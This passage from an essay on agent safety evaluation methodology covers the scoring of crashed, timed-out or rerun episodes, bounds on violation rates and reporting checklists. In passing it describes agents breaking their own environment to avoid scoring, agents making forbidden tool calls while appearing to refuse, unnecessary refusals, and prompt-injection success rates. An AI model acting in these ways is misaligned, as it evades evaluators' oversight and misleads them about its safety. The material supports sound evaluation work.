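| Report them as a separate category | 9% to 19% | None |

*SpatialBench* (2025), a set of biology tasks, counts crashed attempts as failures and calls this rule conservative. That is true for a success score, but in a safety test the same rule makes the agent look safer, because a failed task usually isn't a violation.

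If a share b of episodes breaks and the agent violates the rule in a share v of the rest, the overall violation rate lies between v(1 − b) and v(1 − b) + b. This range is b wide no matter how many episodes the evaluator runs. With 10% of episodes broken, an evaluator can't distinguish a 2% violation rate from a 4% one, even with a million episodes, without an assumption about the broken episodes. Sampling error widens the range further. In the example, the 95% limits that account for both broken episodes and sampling error run from about 5% to 28%.

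Reading the broken trajectories can narrow the range. If the agent had already violated the rule in three of the ten before they broke, those three count as violations regardless of what would have followed, and the range becomes 12% to 19%.

### Why dropping broken episodes biases the rate

Each extra step is another chance for the episode to crash or the agent to violate a rule. Suppose half the tasks take 10 steps and half take 50, and each step has a 1% chance of a violation and an independent 1% chance of a crash. Without crashes, 10% of short episodes and 39% of long ones would contain a violation, or about 25% overall. Crashes also end 10% of the short episodes and 39% of the long ones. Dropping the crashed episodes therefore removes more long episodes than short ones, and the measured violation rate falls to 22%.

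Evaluators can handle crashed episodes the way medical researchers handle patients who leave a trial early. For each step, the evaluator takes the episodes still running without a violation and calculates the share that get through the step safely. Multiplying these shares gives the chance of completing a whole episode without a violation. Applied separately to the short and long tasks, this method recovers the 10% and 39%. The method assumes that crashes are unrelated to what the agent was about to do.

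That assumption fails when the agent causes the crash, for example by filling the machine's memory or disabling its own network connection. In *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage servers, the evaluator retries without recording a score if the setup fails before the agent starts. Once the agent has started, every attempt counts, so an agent "cannot earn a retry by breaking its own environment". If the damage prevents the grader from running, the attempt scores zero.

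In a safety test, scoring a broken episode as zero isn't enough. If the agent destroyed the system it was managing, that may be the worst violation in the test, so a person should read the trajectory. An agent can also drive away a simulated user, for example by asking the same question five times, and it is then partly responsible for the episode ending early.

### Where to draw the line

Many benchmarks treat infrastructure failures differently from agent failures, but their rules differ. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on customer-management software, *Group of Skills* (2026) studies how agents retrieve saved skills, and *ThunderSync* (2026) is about faster agent training.

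| Source | Infrastructure failure | Agent reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|
| *SpatialBench* | Counts as a failure | Counts as a failure |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | Dropped | Counts as a failure if a person confirms that the agent wasn't converging |
| *Group of Skills* | Dropped, after a rerun in some cases | Counts as a failure |
| *ThunderSync* | Rerun with the same task and seed | Counts as a failure |
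| *InfraBench* | Rerun only if the agent hasn't started | Graded on the state the agent left |

Counting every timeout as a failure can be too harsh. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software*. When they graded timed-out episodes on the state the agent had left, 11.8% passed. A timed-out episode can also contain a completed violation, so a safety grader should examine it in the same way.

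Before analysing why agents failed, Buchanan and colleagues removed about 27% of episodes as infrastructure errors. With that many missing, an agent that passed 60% of the remaining episodes could have an overall success rate between 44% and 71%.

Readers can't calculate such a range from most published scores. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reported the number of failed or skipped episodes beside the headline score. Among the scoring procedures they found, 31 dropped failures without showing how many, 11 included them in the score, and 9 logged them elsewhere.

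How a report counts missing fixes can affect a comparison even when the agents use the same model. SWE-agent and Agentless are coding systems that both used GPT-4o. Out of 500 tasks, SWE-agent submitted no fix for 50 and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing fixes count as failures and by 13.3 if those tasks are left out. The 15.6-point lead is fairer if the agents gave up, but the 13.3-point lead may be fairer if their servers crashed.

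### Reruns and the rule that governs them

Rerunning only the failures raises the measured success rate, because each failure gets a second attempt while successes are not retested. An agent with a 60% success rate would score 84% if the evaluator reran every failure once and kept the second result.

Evaluators can easily bias results by accident if they look for faults only in episodes with bad outcomes. Suppose 20% of episodes contain a brief tool fault that has no effect on the outcome. If the evaluator checks only the failures and reruns those with the fault, a success rate of 60% rises to about 65%. If the evaluator checks only the violations, a violation rate of 10% falls to about 8%. Rerunning every episode with the fault, including the successful and safe ones, would leave both rates unchanged on average.

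Rerunning broken episodes under a neutral rule still leaves the same bias as dropping them. If the machine crashes whenever the agent installs a large package, rerunning until an episode finishes selects the episodes in which the agent chose a lighter approach. For a single task, the expected result is the same as from dropping the crashed episodes, but rerunning keeps the planned number of episodes for every task. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which excludes unscored runs, warns that its scores on one benchmark differ from published ones because run completion determined which tasks it included.

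If only the grader failed, the evaluator can grade the finished work again without running a new episode. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build interactive worlds from videos, does this. If the environment crashed, restoring the last snapshot before the crash at least preserves the agent's choices up to that snapshot.

The evaluator should write the rule for broken episodes before seeing any results. The rule should define each kind of failure, limit the number of reruns, and specify what happens if an episode still breaks. The person who classifies the failures should see the logs but not the grades. *ThunderSync* records every retry and treats the evaluation as incomplete if a task stays unavailable, so nobody can improve the score by quietly removing a troublesome task.

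### What the report should contain

1. The environment's version and the dates of testing, so that readers can tell a change in the agent from a change in the environment. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and some agents' scores moved by up to 12 points. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends giving the exact commit hash, which identifies one saved version of the code.

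2. The user model, its prompt and its sampling settings, because a different simulated user can change both the agent's score and its opportunities to break a rule. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) gives a temperature of 0.7 for the user and 0 for the agent, and says that no runs were missing because of model errors.

3. Time and resource limits, because they can look like differences in ability. *CRM-Agent-Bench* allows 30 turns and 1,200 seconds per task, or 40 seconds per turn if the agent uses them all, so a slow server could cause failures. Buchanan and colleagues found a gap of about 30 points between two scaffolds with GPT-5.4 mini, which shrank to 5 points when they extended the time limit.

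4. The fault policy, including any deliberate faults, their rates, automatic retries and the rule for reruns. Without it, readers can't tell whether a tool failure was part of the test or an accident.

5. The number of episodes per task and in total. A violation that appears in one of three episodes is much weaker evidence about a task than one that appears in 20 of 60.

6. Broken episodes by cause, separately for each model. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, scored 2,062 of 2,073 planned episodes in its additional experiments. The 11 missing ones could change a rate across all of these episodes by at most about half a point.

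7. The interval and what it covers, because an interval for these particular tasks may be far too narrow for new ones.

8. The stored trajectories, so that others can apply a different rule without running new episodes. Masters and colleagues reanalysed 4,855 published responses that a safety benchmark called GAP had labelled safe based on their text. In 1,002 of them, the agent had also made a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of those it had visibly refused the request.

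If privacy prevents publishing the full trajectories, the report can still list what it leaves out and why. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also asks evaluators to state whether a test affected other people or live systems. Every report on agents with internet access should include this.

### What readers can recover from published reports

BLINDSPOT is unusually open about its method. Asif and colleagues publish prompt templates, outcome definitions and the share of episodes without a clear outcome for each model. But the paper doesn't name the model that plays the user, and it gives no turn limit, test dates or number of episodes per model. It says that the environment can inject tool failures but not how often it did, so readers can't separate planned failures from accidents. (The released code and data may fill some of these gaps.)

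Episodes without a clear outcome stay in the denominator of the unsafe rate, so they lower it just as safe episodes do. Claude Opus 4.6 has an unsafe rate of 4% and GPT-5.6 Luna 5%, and each had no clear outcome in 2% of episodes. If that share also holds for the adversarial episodes, the unsafe rates could be 4% to 6% and 5% to 7%, so the order of the two models is uncertain. Broken episodes were more common among less safe models, rising from 2% for the four safest to 5% for the two least safe.

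Llama-3.3-70B completed 97% of the permitted tasks and unnecessarily refused 10%. Each episode should have only one outcome, yet these two add up to 107%, which is too much to be rounding. At least one figure must be wrong or use a different denominator from the one in the definitions.

AGENTS4D, the test of office agents described earlier, does better on several points. Readers can work out the month of testing, the number of attempts per case and what the interval covers. The researchers also report the unsafe rate before and after the exclusions, so readers can see their effect.

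System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, often summarise safety results in words. Anthropic writes in the Claude Opus 4.8 card that reckless and destructive actions are "substantially reduced". In the Claude Opus 5 card, it reports that the model produced fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in a new multi-turn test on election integrity. Neither statement includes a rate or a number of episodes, so readers need the detailed results to judge the size of the improvement.

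A report may also need to state how many scenarios it tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads). After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Mythos 5, and 2.0% for Opus 5. If each attack scenario is independent, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5.5% and 2.0% takes about 460 scenarios per model. For 2.6% and 2.0%, it takes about 9,800. Readers therefore need the number of scenarios to judge whether Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5 is more than chance.

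Capability scores sometimes come with better documentation. For Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench score, Buchanan and colleagues could list the scaffold, the resource limits and the number of episodes per task (5 to 15, run in staggered batches). They could also see that OpenAI's models ran in a different scaffold, Codex. In their own tests, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in the scaffold Anthropic used for Opus 4.6, so readers know not to attribute the whole gap between the companies' scores to the models.

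### Quick tests for a published claim

Suppose a developer claims that a new agent is safer than an old one. A reader can check the claim with a few questions:

- Is the difference larger than the run-to-run standard deviation? For one run of each agent, it should be about 2.8 times as large to be significant at the 5% level. If the standard deviation is 3 points, a 4-point improvement could easily be chance.
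- Did the evaluator test both agents in the same period and with the same setup? If the old agent's score comes from last year, the evaluator should have retested it alongside the new one.
- Do the outcomes add up to 100% of the planned episodes? A shortfall may mean that some episodes are missing, and a total well above 100% means that the categories overlap or the denominators differ.
- Were broken episodes equally common? Suppose the new agent has violations in 5% of its episodes and another 8% broke, while the old one has violations in 9% and only 1% broke. The new agent's rate could be anywhere from 5% to 13%, and the old one's from 9% to 10%, so the new agent may be no safer.
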